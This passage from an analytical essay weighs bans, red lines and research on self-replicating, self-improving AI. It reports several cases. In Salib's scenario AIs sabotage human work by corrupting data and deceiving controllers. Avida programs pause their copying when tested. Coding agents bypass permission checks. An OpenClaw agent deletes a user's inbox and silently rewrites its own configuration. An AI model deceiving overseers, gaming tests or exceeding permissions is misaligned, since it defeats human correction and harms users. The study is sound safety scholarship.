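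Now suppose that users can install the chatbot on their own computers, and that the versions best at persuading them to do so spread the most. People still make every copy, but selection no longer depends on a single measure that someone could change. Finally, suppose that the chatbot can rent servers and copy itself, so it no longer has to persuade users. Only this last case is feral by Boudry and Friederich's definition, but blind selection began earlier, when the company stopped knowing what it was selecting for.

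### What Boudry concedes

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems that had competed for survival over many generations might well resist anyone who tried to switch them off. They use an example from the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who imagines a walled "Robotic Park" where millions of robots fight for control of a factory and the winners get to print offspring.

This is why Boudry backs the ban on releasing self-replicating agents. He still thinks some will eventually get loose, by accident or because someone releases them on purpose. He also doubts that anyone could predict which kinds of feral AI would cause trouble, let alone prevent every way they could arise. When some do get loose, he plans to use obedient AI to hunt them down.

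He is fairly calm about this partly because people have controlled the evolution of AI throughout its history, whereas the virus that caused COVID-19 came from a lineage that had long evolved in wild hosts. A reader commenting on Boudry's essay makes a similar point about feral dogs, which keep many of the traits that people bred into their ancestors and are more likely to lick people than bite them.

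This is a good reason to expect the first escaped agents to resemble the ones people were already using. It is less reassuring if those were hacking agents. It is also little help in predicting the hundredth generation, which software might reach within days.

Domesticated animals also show how long an escaped population can last. According to Lord and colleagues, between 76% and 83% of dogs live outside direct human control, and free-living pigs cause an estimated $800 million in damage a year in the United States alone. Dogs, cats and pigs thrive in many places despite intensive efforts to cull or sterilise them.

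Lord and colleagues would define a population as domestic if it can't sustain itself outside an environment that people have made, whether or not people control it. Nearly all house cats qualify, including strays. In one study, camera traps recorded for 4,000 nights in a forest with scattered farms and photographed cats only at farms still in use. Escaped AI would be domestic for as long as it needed people to maintain its computers and power supply. People could use that dependence against it, but dependence alone wouldn't let them choose which copies it makes, just as a farmer whose barn supports stray cats doesn't choose which kittens are born.

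Escaped AI might not evolve blindly either. Boudry and Friederich suggest that sufficiently intelligent systems would plan their own evolution, and they see no reason why this should be blinder than breeding by humans. They may be right, but humans would not be steering that evolution.

### Why an AI might decline to improve itself

An AI that could direct its own evolution might also have reasons to leave itself alone. The economist Joshua Gans (2018), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, makes this argument with a model of an imaginary "jungle" economy, where the strong can take everything from the weak. The AI in his model wants only to make paperclips. He ranks humans by strength from 0 to 1 and writes f(s) for the resources held by a human of strength s. If reaching strength y costs c(y), the AI's net resources are

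$$R(y)=\int_0^y f(s)\,ds-c(y)$$

The integral adds up everything held by people weaker than the AI. As the AI gets stronger, the amount it takes grows at the rate f(y) and its cost grows at the rate c′(y), the slope of the cost curve. If f(y) is greater than c′(y) at every level of strength, the AI keeps gaining strength until it is stronger than everyone and takes everything.

Gans then assumes instead that the AI can improve only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals, and that gaining power requires a specialist in gaining power. The specialist would become stronger than the paperclip AI and take its resources too. The paperclip AI would end up making no paperclips, so it never switches the specialist on. It will switch on a research AI, which can find better ways to make paperclips but can't seize anything. The paperclip AI then has to get its materials through trade, and humans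 are no worse off.

The weakest premise, as Gans recognises, is that greater power requires a separate AI. If a single system could grow more powerful and keep its original goals, it would take everything after all. Gans leaves open whether such a system is possible. Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its own tools, shows that at least modest improvements don't require a separate agent.

In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib tries to do without that premise. He argues that an AI considering a more capable version of itself can't be sure that the new system will share its goals, just as people can't be sure that an AI will share theirs. When he writes that an AI would "fear" this, he means only that it would act as if it did.

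Suppose people train an AI to make paperclips, and it learns to value bending metal into the right shape because bending earned it rewards. It then trains a better version of itself using the same rewards. The new version discovers that casting paperclips is faster and learns to value casting. This is progress by the original standard, but the first AI, which valued bending, must now compete with a stronger AI for metal.

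Salib supports this with an experiment in which researchers trained an AI to open chests with keys. Chests outnumbered keys during training, so collecting every key always helped. When the researchers later provided twice as many keys as chests, the AI kept collecting keys it had no use for, because it had learned to pursue keys, which had merely accompanied success in training.

The argument also applies to copying. If an AI wants to maximise the metal it bends itself, an exact copy will want to maximise the metal the copy bends, so the two become competitors. Some critics object that an AI rewriting its own code isn't creating a rival. Salib, posting on the Alignment Forum as petersalib, answers that the modified AI might still have different goals and would not want to change back.

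Whether an AI holds back from improving itself depends on the order in which it learns to do three things: make the improvements, recognise their risk, and give a successor its own goals. Salib thinks recognising the risk is easiest, because most people can follow the argument, while only a few can improve the best AI and nobody knows how to align it reliably. He therefore predicts that progress will stall for a time around human level, at least if the AIs get to decide. If people carried on regardless, Salib suggests, the AIs could sabotage the work by corrupting data, adding bugs or damaging hardware, which would mean deceiving the people meant to control them.

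Salib's weakest premise is that the danger to an AI's goals outweighs the benefit of improvement. He considers retraining, copying and faster hardware, but an agent that writes itself a better debugging tool doesn't change its weights and probably keeps most of its goals. Even an improvement that puts its goals at risk could be worth making. Suppose an AI that cares only about the expected number of paperclips has 100 tonnes of metal, and a stronger successor could obtain a billion tonnes. The AI should build the successor if the chance that it will share the AI's goals is better than one in ten million.

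Salib's argument also fits badly with Boudry's. Salib needs AI systems that have goals and act to protect them, while Boudry maintains that current systems have no goals beyond what people have programmed into them. If Boudry is right, an agent has no reason to refuse an instruction to improve itself. The agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine did rewrite their code as instructed. An AI that refused for Salib's reasons would no longer be the obedient animal that Boudry describes.

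## The case for a ban

In Salib's argument, the AI decides whether to improve itself, while in Boudry's, the people who build and buy AI decide. Supporters of a ban want to take some decisions away from both the AI and these people, but they disagree about which ones. Some of their proposals would let laboratories keep studying self-copying agents, and others would end that research.

### Four kinds of ban

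The narrowest proposal is to ban the release of self-replicating agents. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry support this, as does Boudry. People could still build such agents and study them in a sandbox.

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from technology, suggests banning the development of "intrinsically dangerous" AI in a note to *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of a 2025 essay. The ban would include systems that replicate and evolve, can improve themselves autonomously, or are designed to escape confinement. He makes no exception for laboratories. Once a company has spent heavily on a system, he argues, it will be under great pressure to use it, and other people will be tempted to leak or steal it.

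An approval rule would let AI systems copy or improve themselves only if people agree to it and help. Scientists from China and the West proposed this rule in Beijing in 2024, and it would still allow approved laboratory work. Two more recent appeals, Brakel's *We must pressure AI companies* (2026) and AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026*, are stricter. They call for limits on recursive self-improvement until developers can do it safely, so a company's own approval would not be enough. Brakel expects research to make it safe, but neither appeal specifies how much self-improvement a laboratory could run for that research.

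The most sweeping proposal would forbid anyone to develop superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued for this in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* describes how such a ban might work. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, presented the paper at the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI). Their ban would also cover research that leads towards superintelligence, but would permit work on narrow applications such as medical diagnosis. It would last until people could develop superintelligence safely, whereas a US bill would ban superintelligence permanently, according to *Sanders unveils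 bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026).

The four bans would treat the same activity quite differently:

| Activity | Release ban | Building ban | Approval rule | Superintelligence ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A laboratory runs a self-copying agent in a sandbox | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed if people approve and help | Allowed if it uses an existing model and doesn't advance AI |
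| The Darwin Gödel Machine experiment | Allowed | Forbidden | Unclear | Probably restricted |
| A hobbyist releases a self-copying agent built on an existing model | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Not directly covered |
| A company's engineers train a much larger model | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |

It is unclear whether the approval rule would prohibit the Darwin Gödel Machine, because the researchers approved the experiment but not each rewrite. The superintelligence ban would probably restrict the experiment because it made agents more capable, even though the researchers trained no new model.

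The hobbyist's case matters more for this debate because a ban on superintelligence would leave today's models running, and agents built on them could still copy themselves and evolve. Anyone worried about that would need a release ban as well.

### Why steering might fail

The case for the widest ban begins with alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. Training adjusts hundreds of billions of weights or more, and nobody can set them by hand to give a model a chosen goal. Scher and colleagues point out that developers still can't stop users from prompting models to give forbidden answers, or models from lying and exploiting loopholes in their tasks. They expect much harder problems with superintelligence.

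If they are right, moving the decisions to a central authority doesn't help, because regulators don't know how to align advanced AI either.

Boudry would answer that newer models do better on alignment tests. That is evidence that selection works on systems people can still check and correct. The disagreement is about whether selection will keep working once the systems are more capable than the people testing them, and results from today's models can't settle that.

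Mistakes would also be harder to undo. A breeder who produces a vicious dog can learn from the failure and breed from a different dog next time. Scher and colleagues think the hardest alignment problems will appear only when AI is so capable that people could not recover from a failure. Steering would then have to succeed every time. If each new generation of AI carried a 1% chance of an unrecoverable mistake, the chance of at least one such mistake over 50 generations would be about 40%.

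Scher and colleagues don't think governments can wait for clearer signs of danger, because nobody can reliably predict when a model will acquire a dangerous ability. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) also urges governments not to wait for "another warning shot". Once a dangerous model exists, an authority would also have to control what people do with it, which Scher and colleagues expect to be much more invasive than controlling training.

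### Why the ban would cover research

Under the proposed agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition of states. Nobody could train a model using more than 10²⁴ operations. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring, while smaller ones would need neither. The upper limit is low enough to rule out two open-weight models from 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, which each took about four or five times as many operations. Aguirre's proposed cap starts at 10²⁷, a thousand times higher.

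The coalition would enforce its limits by locating the world's AI chips and forbidding anyone to keep more than 16 Nvidia H100s, or the equivalent, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

Better algorithms would undermine these limits. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. If a model takes $C_0$ operations to train today, an equally capable one in n years will take

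$$C_n=\frac{C_0}{3^n}$$

A model that needs the full 10²⁴ operations to train today would need fewer than 10²² in just over four years, so anyone could then train it without approval. Sixteen H100s, each doing roughly 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, would take about two years to do 10²⁴ operations and about a week to do 10²². If the number of operations needed fell sixfold each year, the coalition would have only about two and a half years before this happened.

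The coalition could keep lowering its thresholds, but it would have to monitor smaller and smaller clusters, and eventually home computers. A single breakthrough could force such a change with little warning. The transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of progress at the usual rate.

The case for a ban extends to research that never leads to a release, because a sandbox that confines an agent can't confine a method that the researchers publish. The Darwin Gödel Machine improved its agents without retraining the model, so a cap on training would not have prevented the improvement. Anyone who reads about the method can try it on a stronger model.

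Yudkowsky and Soares make the same case in *Why a research ban?*, part of the online supplement to their book. They accept that no law can stop scientists from thinking about algorithms in private. But they expect that a ban on publishing new ones would deter perhaps 99.9% of people and nearly all corporations, and that police and intelligence agencies could deal with the rest.

Whether that would be enough depends on how many people could make the next breakthrough. The full version of *An International Agreement* (2025), which includes a draft treaty, estimates that leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, while millions of people have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. If one in a thousand could make the breakthrough, that would be five people from the first group but thousands from the second. To keep track of them, the draft suggests interviewing researchers, monitoring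 where they work and placing auditors in high-risk organisations. It also suggests incentives, citing a centre founded in 1994 to keep former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful jobs.

The argument is much weaker against research that doesn't make AI more capable. A study that counts how often existing agents copy themselves doesn't make the next model cheaper to train. The draft treaty allows for this by restricting only research that would materially advance superintelligence or make the treaty harder to verify. It divides that research into a prohibited category and a controlled one, which could continue under monitoring.

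Experiments on self-modification are harder to classify. To learn how far agents can improve themselves, researchers have to let them improve, and a successful experiment may produce a method that the treaty would prohibit.

### What became of the Beijing red line

International opposition to self-improving AI predates the MIRI proposal. In March 2024, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, produced the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) in Beijing. One of the statement's five red lines is that no AI should "be able to copy or improve itself" unless people explicitly approve and assist. This covers both exact copies and new systems of similar or greater ability.

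The signatories wanted governments to register large models and training runs, and wanted developers to prove that their systems would not cross the red lines. They also proposed denying countries access to global markets if their rules fell short. According to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, the scientists presented the proposal to senior Chinese officials on the second day, and the officials were enthusiastic.

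The words "be able to" make the rule stricter than it may seem. An agent that can run commands on the machine where its weights are stored may be able to copy itself, even if it never does. A developer could comply by blocking the agent's access to its weights, but the agent would still have the skills to copy itself if it got access elsewhere.

At the Seoul summit that May, 27 countries and the European Union agreed to work on risk thresholds, as Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 27 nations and EU to set red lines* reported. Companies voluntarily committed not to develop or deploy systems whose risks they couldn't sufficiently reduce. When the scientists met again in Venice, their *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* called for developers to show national authorities that their systems would not cross the Beijing lines.

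Diplomacy lagged behind the technology. In March 2025, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* reported that AI systems had made working copies of themselves without human help. Six months later, campaigners at the UN General Assembly asked governments to agree on red lines for AI by the end of 2026.

Governments have since moved towards testing and oversight. In September 2026, more than 20 leaders and ministers signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the office of Finland's president. They asked for mandatory testing before deployment and for countries to consider creating an international institution, but didn't call for a ban on self-copying or self-improving AI. The published list of signatories doesn't include the United States or China. The *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) followed in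 November with a commitment to a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models and managing their risks.

AI Safety Connect welcomed the September call but complained that companies still set, measure and judge their own limits on self-improvement. It asked governments to open negotiations on a shared threshold and an authority to verify it. Those negotiations had not begun more than two years after the Beijing meeting.

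### Refusal, power and lost benefits

A ban that bound only the countries willing to sign it would achieve little, and it would leave the banned work to whoever was least worried about its dangers. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped but didn't enforce the ban elsewhere, the next competitor would probably catch up within a couple of years.

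In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that leaders who understood the danger would want to join a ban, since superintelligence would kill them too. If a government pursued it anyway, Yudkowsky and Soares would warn it that other governments would treat its project as a threat to their own lives, and they would accept military force as a last resort. They cite the limited US strike on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025 as a precedent.

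This reply requires leaders to be nearly certain of disaster. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that a reckless state might go ahead if it saw a 95% chance of great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. Scher and colleagues think that even a 10% chance of extinction should be enough to make governments stop. That risk may well justify stopping, but if a reckless state might accept a 5% chance, some governments might also accept 10%.

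The nuclear comparison also has a serious weakness. North Korea built nuclear weapons despite international law, and the world survived because North Korea has not used them. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, a single state that built superintelligence would doom everyone, so an AI ban would have to work better than the nuclear controls they offer as a model. The draft treaty's commentary is more careful. It cites past treaties as evidence that states can adopt such measures, without assuming they will work.

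Enforcing the ban would give governments more power. Under the draft treaty, the coalition's Executive Council, initially the United States and China, could be given a way to switch off chips remotely if it couldn't verify how people were using them. In *Isn’t this handing too much power to governments?*, Yudkowsky and Soares answer that governments already ban dangerous technologies such as chemical weapons, and that this ban would apply to governments too. They add that a ban adopted soon would intrude little on ordinary life because advanced AI still requires large numbers of specialised chips.

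Scher and colleagues argue that having no ban would be worse, because control of superintelligence might then rest with one to ten people. But those people would gain that control only if someone solved alignment first, which Scher and colleagues consider unlikely on the current path. Their better argument is that a ban would leave time to build institutions before anyone could hold such power. Aguirre suggests dividing control over enforcement too, by making chips require signed permission from several authorities so that no single authority could decide who used them.

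The benefits people would lose are harder to dismiss. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their proposed halt would sacrifice useful abilities and impose costs on industry and financial markets. They would keep current AI services running and encourage specialised work on drug discovery and self-driving cars. That exemption helps less where the best tool is a general-purpose model, because the treaty may forbid the improvements that would help medicine.

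Suppose a ban lasted 20 years and delayed medical advances that would have saved a million lives a year. The delay would lead to 20 million deaths, or 0.25% of a world population of eight billion. Counting only deaths among people alive today, the ban would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than a quarter of a percentage point. For someone who puts that chance at 10%, the ban would have to remove just over a fortieth of the risk. Someone who puts it at one in a thousand would reject even a perfectly effective ban, unless they also counted future generations or other harms.

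### Why stopping might be easier than directing

To enforce this ban, an authority would have to inspect data centres, trace chips and decide which research was legal. That is a demanding form of central control, so anyone who doubts that governments can steer AI has good reason to doubt that they can stop it. The case for a ban therefore depends on AI being easier to stop than to steer, and supporters have several reasons to think it is.

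An authority only has to find a large training run to stop it, whereas directing AI requires judging what a system will do, and perhaps what its descendants will do. Aguirre points out that computing power is easy to measure and audit, while software crosses borders and changes instantly. A handful of companies also dominate the supply of AI chips. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC makes the great majority of the most advanced processors, and only ASML builds the machines that etch them. Aguirre argues that not building advanced AI is in a sense easy, because building it takes enormous effort and expense.

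Stopping by mistake is also easier to correct than continuing by mistake. Governments could lift a halt that turned out to be unnecessary, but they could not reverse the release of a superintelligence that had taken control. Lifting the halt would still come too late for people who had died waiting for a medical advance.

These reasons apply mainly to training large models, and much less to an agent that rewrites its own tools or a hobbyist who releases a self-copying agent, because neither needs a large data centre. The draft treaty's commentary concedes that a few researchers using common hardware could also be hard to detect. A narrow ban on releasing self-replicating agents would be a smaller loss to society than a ban on superintelligence, but an authority would have fewer physical signs to look for.

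The case for stopping also depends on how capable existing models are. In 2025, the draft treaty's commentary assumed that running them would do little to advance superintelligence, so the coalition could concentrate on stopping new training. It warned that checking what existing models were doing would be much harder. By July 2026, more than 1,300 AI developers and corporate leaders were warning that they "could be close to automating AI research", according to the Arms Control Association's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*. If existing models can do that research, tracking only human researchers and new training runs would miss much of it.

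Fortune (2026) reported that the developers wanted the US government to support international work on tools that could slow development later. They did not ask for an immediate halt. Scher and colleagues fear that waiting will make any halt harder to enforce, and progress since their proposal supports that concern. But that progress also makes it less certain that their proposed ban would still work.

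Even the proposed ban would involve some steering. For medium-sized training runs, inspectors would check that developers used only approved methods, and an international body would decide which research to prohibit and which to allow under supervision. Its officials would be choosing how AI could develop, and they would need to understand AI well enough to make those decisions correctly.

Leaders would also need to know when to lift the ban. Scher and colleagues suggest waiting until alignment researchers have spent years successfully solving problems and agree on methods that would work for superintelligence. Those researchers would have to make that progress using only the models the ban allowed. If they couldn't, leaders might eventually have to choose between keeping a ban that a secret project could break and building superintelligence themselves.

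## The case for studying how AI systems adapt before trying to steer them

Officials who had to decide when to lift a ban on advanced AI would need to know how AI systems change. So would a government trying to control replication, or a company choosing which of its agents to copy. Some researchers therefore want to study how AI systems adapt before anyone tries to steer them. Spelled out, the argument runs:

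1. To steer a population of AI systems, people have to change which variants arise, what those variants pass on, or which of them leave the most copies.
2. The effect of any such change depends on how the systems adapt to it.
3. A measure based on a wrong account of how they adapt can favour the very variants it targets.
4. So people need to understand how the systems adapt before they try to steer them.

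An attempt to control self-copying programs backfired in Avida, a platform for digital evolution. The evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey (2023) describes how Charles Ofria, one of Avida's early developers, tried to stop fast-copying programs from taking over. Ofria moved each new mutant into a separate test environment, measured how fast it copied itself and eliminated any that outpaced its parent. This worked until mutants evolved that could recognise the test environment. They paused their copying during the test, then returned to the main population and dominated it. When Ofria varied the test environment at random, mutants evolved that hedged their bets.

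Ofria had assumed that a program copies itself as fast in the test as anywhere else. This was reasonable at first, but his rule made it false. Studying the original programs for another year might not have warned him, because the mutants that beat the test evolved only after he began using it. He found out by trying the rule and watching it fail. The example confirms that mistaken measures can backfire, but it also weakens the case for studying before steering, since some of the knowledge people need comes only from attempts to steer.

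The conclusion can also be read as a strong claim, that nobody can steer AI systems without knowing how they adapt, or a weak one, that people can steer them without that knowledge but would do it better with it. A government that accepts the strong claim has to wait for research, while one that accepts the weak claim can act now and improve its measures later.

### Who wants study first

Rana and Singh come closest to the strong claim. They argue that regulators need "a reproducible framework" for recognising an evolvable deployment before they can control its replication or heredity, or reshape selection. Their argument requires regulators to know which systems need controls, but not to fully understand how those systems adapt.

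In *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025) want researchers to examine the risks of open-ended AI before large-scale deployment, rather than just before attempts to control it. Open-ended AI keeps producing things that are new to people but that people can learn to predict. They also want governments to require audits of sufficiently capable systems, but they don't want broad limits on development. If research has to come before control and takes years, the systems may be running while regulators wait for the results. Requiring the research before deployment would delay the systems instead.

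Others want both research and restraint. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) suggests temporarily slowing or suspending self-improvement if systems improve faster than people can assess their safety.

Hintze, who has evolved small self-replicating language models in a sandbox, doesn't say whether he prefers study or a ban. He thinks such replicators deserve attention and that experiments on them need precautions. At the end of his paper, he asks any AI model that reads it not to make itself evolve, because evolving replicators become a species of their own, and species compete for resources. He adds that humans don't steer their own lineage either.

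### What researchers would have to find out

*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a field of research on how safety survives, weakens or recovers as AI systems build on their own improvements. It compares two coding agents that accidentally find a way around a permission check. One uses it once and keeps no record. The other saves it as a reusable skill, gets a high score for the task and uses the skill again in later jobs. If a company then trains a model on those jobs, the model may learn the shortcut too, and deleting the saved skill would then no longer remove it.

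Gong and colleagues also warn that finding the same fault in several descendants doesn't prove that they inherited it. Suppose 40 agents derived from one ancestor all bypass a permission check. They may all have inherited a saved skill, in which case deleting it from each of them should solve the problem. Or each may have found the bypass independently because its evaluator rewards finished jobs and ignores permissions, in which case the bypass will come back soon after anyone deletes it. A researcher could remove the skill from some of the agents and run them under a different evaluator, then run an unrelated agent under the original one. If the unrelated agent also starts bypassing the check, the evaluator is at least part of the cause.

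Users who give an agent clear instructions can still be wrong about what it retains. Sheth and colleagues cite a report about OpenClaw, an agent that can act on a user's email. The user had told it to ask before acting. When the agent's working memory filled up, the software compressed it and dropped that instruction, and the agent began deleting the user's inbox. In another reported case, an OpenClaw agent scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file. Nobody noticed the change in its behaviour for two weeks.

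Better records would have helped with the second case. Rana and Singh want developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records covering system prompts, memory states, tool libraries, adapters, model merges, deployment settings and reward models, which score a system's outputs during training. Limiting the requirement to these agents would exempt most ordinary office work, but regulators would still have to define "high-impact".

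To decide which systems need controls, Rana and Singh would have assessors look for five properties. The Darwin Gödel Machine, the experiment in which coding agents rewrote their own code, has a version of each:

| Property | What Rana and Singh include | In the Darwin Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous replication | Creating new instances | A program produces new agents in each round |
| Heritable persistence | Prompts, memories, adapters, tools, code or policies | Each new agent keeps most of its parent's code |
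| Variation | Rewriting, fine-tuning, merging, tool creation or self-modification | Agents rewrite their code |
| Selection pressure | Rewards, benchmarks, engagement, market performance, survival or evasion | A coding benchmark |
| Access to an environment | Browsers, command lines, cloud resources, robots or institutional workflows | A command line and a file editor |

Yet the researchers controlled copying throughout that experiment. If staff copy whichever setup works best, an office assistant that keeps notes, revises them and uses a browser has four of the five properties, and millions of people might use one. The list is a sensible way to find systems that could evolve, but it doesn't measure how dangerous they are. Measuring danger would require the thresholds that Rana and Singh call for, and their letter gives no numbers.

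Rana and Singh propose conditions for releasing agents. Agents must not acquire cloud resources on their own or deploy themselves without supervision. Developers must be able to identify and revoke each variant, run it in a sandbox, keep independent logs of its riskier actions and test whether it still accepts shutdown in unfamiliar conditions. Designing the shutdown tests would take research, but a regulator wouldn't need to know how quickly agents' descendants adapt in order to forbid agents to rent their own servers. Rana and Singh's proposals therefore fit the weak claim better than the strong one.

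### Steering without understanding

The dog breeders in Boudry's example steered without knowing any genetics. They relied on a regularity that geneticists now write as the breeder's equation:

$$\Delta\bar{z}=h^2S$$

Here S is the difference between the average of the chosen parents and that of the whole population, and h², the heritability, is the share of that difference that reappears in the offspring. Suppose a flock averages 3 kg of wool per sheep, and a farmer breeds only from rams and ewes that average 4.5 kg. If their lambs grow up to average 3.5 kg, then S is 1.5 kg, the change is 0.5 kg and the heritability is one third. The farmer can expect a similar response next time without knowing any genetics.

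This refutes the strong claim as a general rule. The evidence is weaker than it could be, because many early breeders weren't aiming for the results they got.

Shepherds also had an easier job than anyone breeding agents, because a sheep can't change its wool when a shepherd inspects it. Ofria's programs behaved differently when he measured them, so he could have recorded steadily slower copying in the test while copying in the main population sped up. A breeder of AI may manage without a theory of adaptation, but needs some way to check that a test still predicts behaviour outside it.

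Quarantine is a similar case. In 1377 the port of Ragusa, now Dubrovnik, made travellers from plague areas wait a month before entering, though scientists didn't identify the plague bacterium until 1894. Isolation could still work, because an infection that reaches nobody new dies out whatever causes it. But officials held travellers and crews while rats, whose fleas carry plague, could run ashore. If they had understood how the disease spread, they would have known to keep the rats on the ship.

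Karl Ulrich, in a 2026 article in *AI and Ethics*, takes an idea from epidemiology for what he calls "steering evolution". He proposes limits on how fast software may replicate, modelled on the number of people each infected person goes on to infect. Suppose each copy of an agent leaves an average of m further copies before someone removes it. If m is below 1, the population shrinks. Starting from N agents, the expected number of further copies before it dies out is

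$$\frac{Nm}{1-m}$$

With 1,000 agents, an m of 0.5 leads to 1,000 further copies, and an m of 0.9 leads to 9,000. If one new copy in 10,000 has a change that lets it evade removal, the chance that at least one evader appears is about 10% under the tighter limit and 59% under the looser one. An authority can see that the tighter limit is safer without understanding how any evader would work. But to decide whether a limit is tight enough, it needs research to estimate how often evaders arise.

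### Studying AI while it improves itself

In *Instrumental succession*, Estep (2026) would let AI self-improvement continue under human supervision and study it as it happens. He sees some merit in Hendrycks's argument about natural selection, but thinks the usual ingredients of natural selection, such as large populations of variants and a steady supply of new variation, are scarce or absent in AI.

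Estep expects control to pass to AI by a different route. Companies protect their models from attack, obtain computing power for them and make them more capable. They do this for their own reasons, but many researchers fear an AI would seek the same things for itself. As companies delegate this work to AI, Estep expects the AI to acquire the tendency to do these things along with the tasks. He compares this to a self-driving car with human controls, which gradually learns from its driver until the steering wheel and pedals no longer do anything.

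He recommends studying, with the help of increasingly capable AI, when people can give up particular oversight jobs while keeping meaningful oversight of the whole system. He would avoid "unnecessary guardrails or technical blocks" to the growth of AI's abilities. He would also avoid blocking communication that lets AI systems merge, because he thinks competition between them is dangerous.

Much depends on which blocks are "unnecessary". Estep gives no test for this, and one purpose of the research would be to find out. He also concedes that oversight becomes hard to sustain once people can't properly review an AI's work. He reports that Anthropic's model Claude had written more than 80% of the company's newly merged code as of May 2026, with engineers mostly directing and reviewing. If Estep is right about where this leads, people will lose the ability to act on the research while it is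 still under way. That is a good reason to build a way to halt self-improvement before anyone has shown that it is necessary. Letting AI systems merge would also make the research harder, since comparing separate lineages is one of the best ways to find out why they differ.

Open-ended AI raises a further problem, because what researchers learn about it goes out of date. Sheth and colleagues borrow a formal definition that makes this clear. Let $A_t$ be what the system produces at time t, $M_t$ what an observer has learned by then, and $\mathcal{L}$ the error in the observer's predictions. The system counts as producing novelty if, for any times t < t′, there is some later time t* for which

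$$E[\mathcal{L}(M_t,A_{t'})] < E[\mathcal{L}(M_t,A_{t^*})]$$

So an observer who stopped learning at time t will always find something later that is harder to predict. The system counts as learnable if, for any t < t′ < t*,

$$E[\mathcal{L}(M_{t'},A_{t^*})] < E[\mathcal{L}(M_t,A_{t^*})]$$

An observer who keeps learning until t′ will therefore predict later outputs better than one who stopped at t. More study of such a system always helps, but a researcher who waited for a complete account before trying to steer it would never start. At most, we can reasonably ask for enough knowledge to choose the next step and continued testing afterwards. Sheth and colleagues call for continuous testing because a safety check at one time reveals little about what the system will produce later.

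### When research creates the hazard

Research on adaptation can also produce the systems people fear. Hintze writes that a small replicator selected to exploit a security weakness is "within reach", and that tiny models can already evolve at little cost. Even in his sandbox, selection produced results he hadn't anticipated, including a sterile replicator that drove its own population extinct. That did no harm, but experimenters can't guarantee that every unexpected result will be harmless.

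As a precaution, Hintze ran the replicators in what he calls "the box", which gave them no network access, stopped them from starting other processes and let each write only to its own directory. The box can contain a replicator, but it can't stop other people from using the method once it is published, which is one reason Yudkowsky and Soares want to ban publication.

Müller and colleagues warn that waiting for research also has a downside. Suppose 100 unauthorised copies of an agent are running and their number doubles every month. After a year of study, there are 409,600. If the study leads to a measure that removes 95% of them, about 20,500 remain.

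Suppose that a crude limit on renting servers slows the doubling to once every three months during the study. The year ends with 1,600 copies, and the same measure leaves 80. The agents still spread, but the research is far more useful when it arrives. The limit could backfire if some copies got round it using a trait that also protected them from the later measure, so an authority should monitor even a stopgap and be ready to drop it.

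### Asilomar and the gain-of-function pause

Biologists faced this choice in the 1970s, when they learned to join DNA from different sources. In July 1974 a committee organised by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter calling for a voluntary moratorium on two kinds of experiment. As *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* recounts, one kind put antibiotic-resistance genes into bacterial species that didn't already have that resistance. The other linked genes from animal viruses to plasmids, the small loops of DNA that bacteria copy and exchange. The committee asked scientists only to think carefully before linking other animal DNA to plasmids.

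According to *Trust in Science*, researchers stopped experiments that combined DNA in new ways because they didn't know what would happen.

In February 1975, scientists met lawyers, physicians and journalists at Asilomar in California. Katja Grace notes in a case study that they met partly to evaluate the moratorium. They replaced it with rules that let most of the work resume. *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* gives two principles behind the rules. Scientists should consider containment when they design an experiment, and they should match its effectiveness to the estimated risk as closely as possible. *CRISPR as agent* adds that the participants set four levels of physical containment. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in 1976 and rapidly relaxed them in the early 1980s. The episode probably delayed the field by no more than two or three years.

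Greenbaum (2026), in *Scientific slop*, attributes the relaxation of the rules to growing competitive pressure. But the feared epidemics also had not occurred, which was a good reason to relax the rules regardless of competition.

Asilomar is strong evidence that restrictions can come before understanding and be relaxed as understanding grows, but weaker evidence that the same approach could be enforced on AI. Gene splicing needed specialised laboratories, many of which depended on public money, whereas a hobbyist can alter an open-weight model at home. Biologists could also use weakened bacteria that struggled to survive outside the laboratory. Hintze's replicators have a similar weakness, because they rely on the box to run their code and sample their offspring, but an agent that can run commands on any rented server doesn't need the box.

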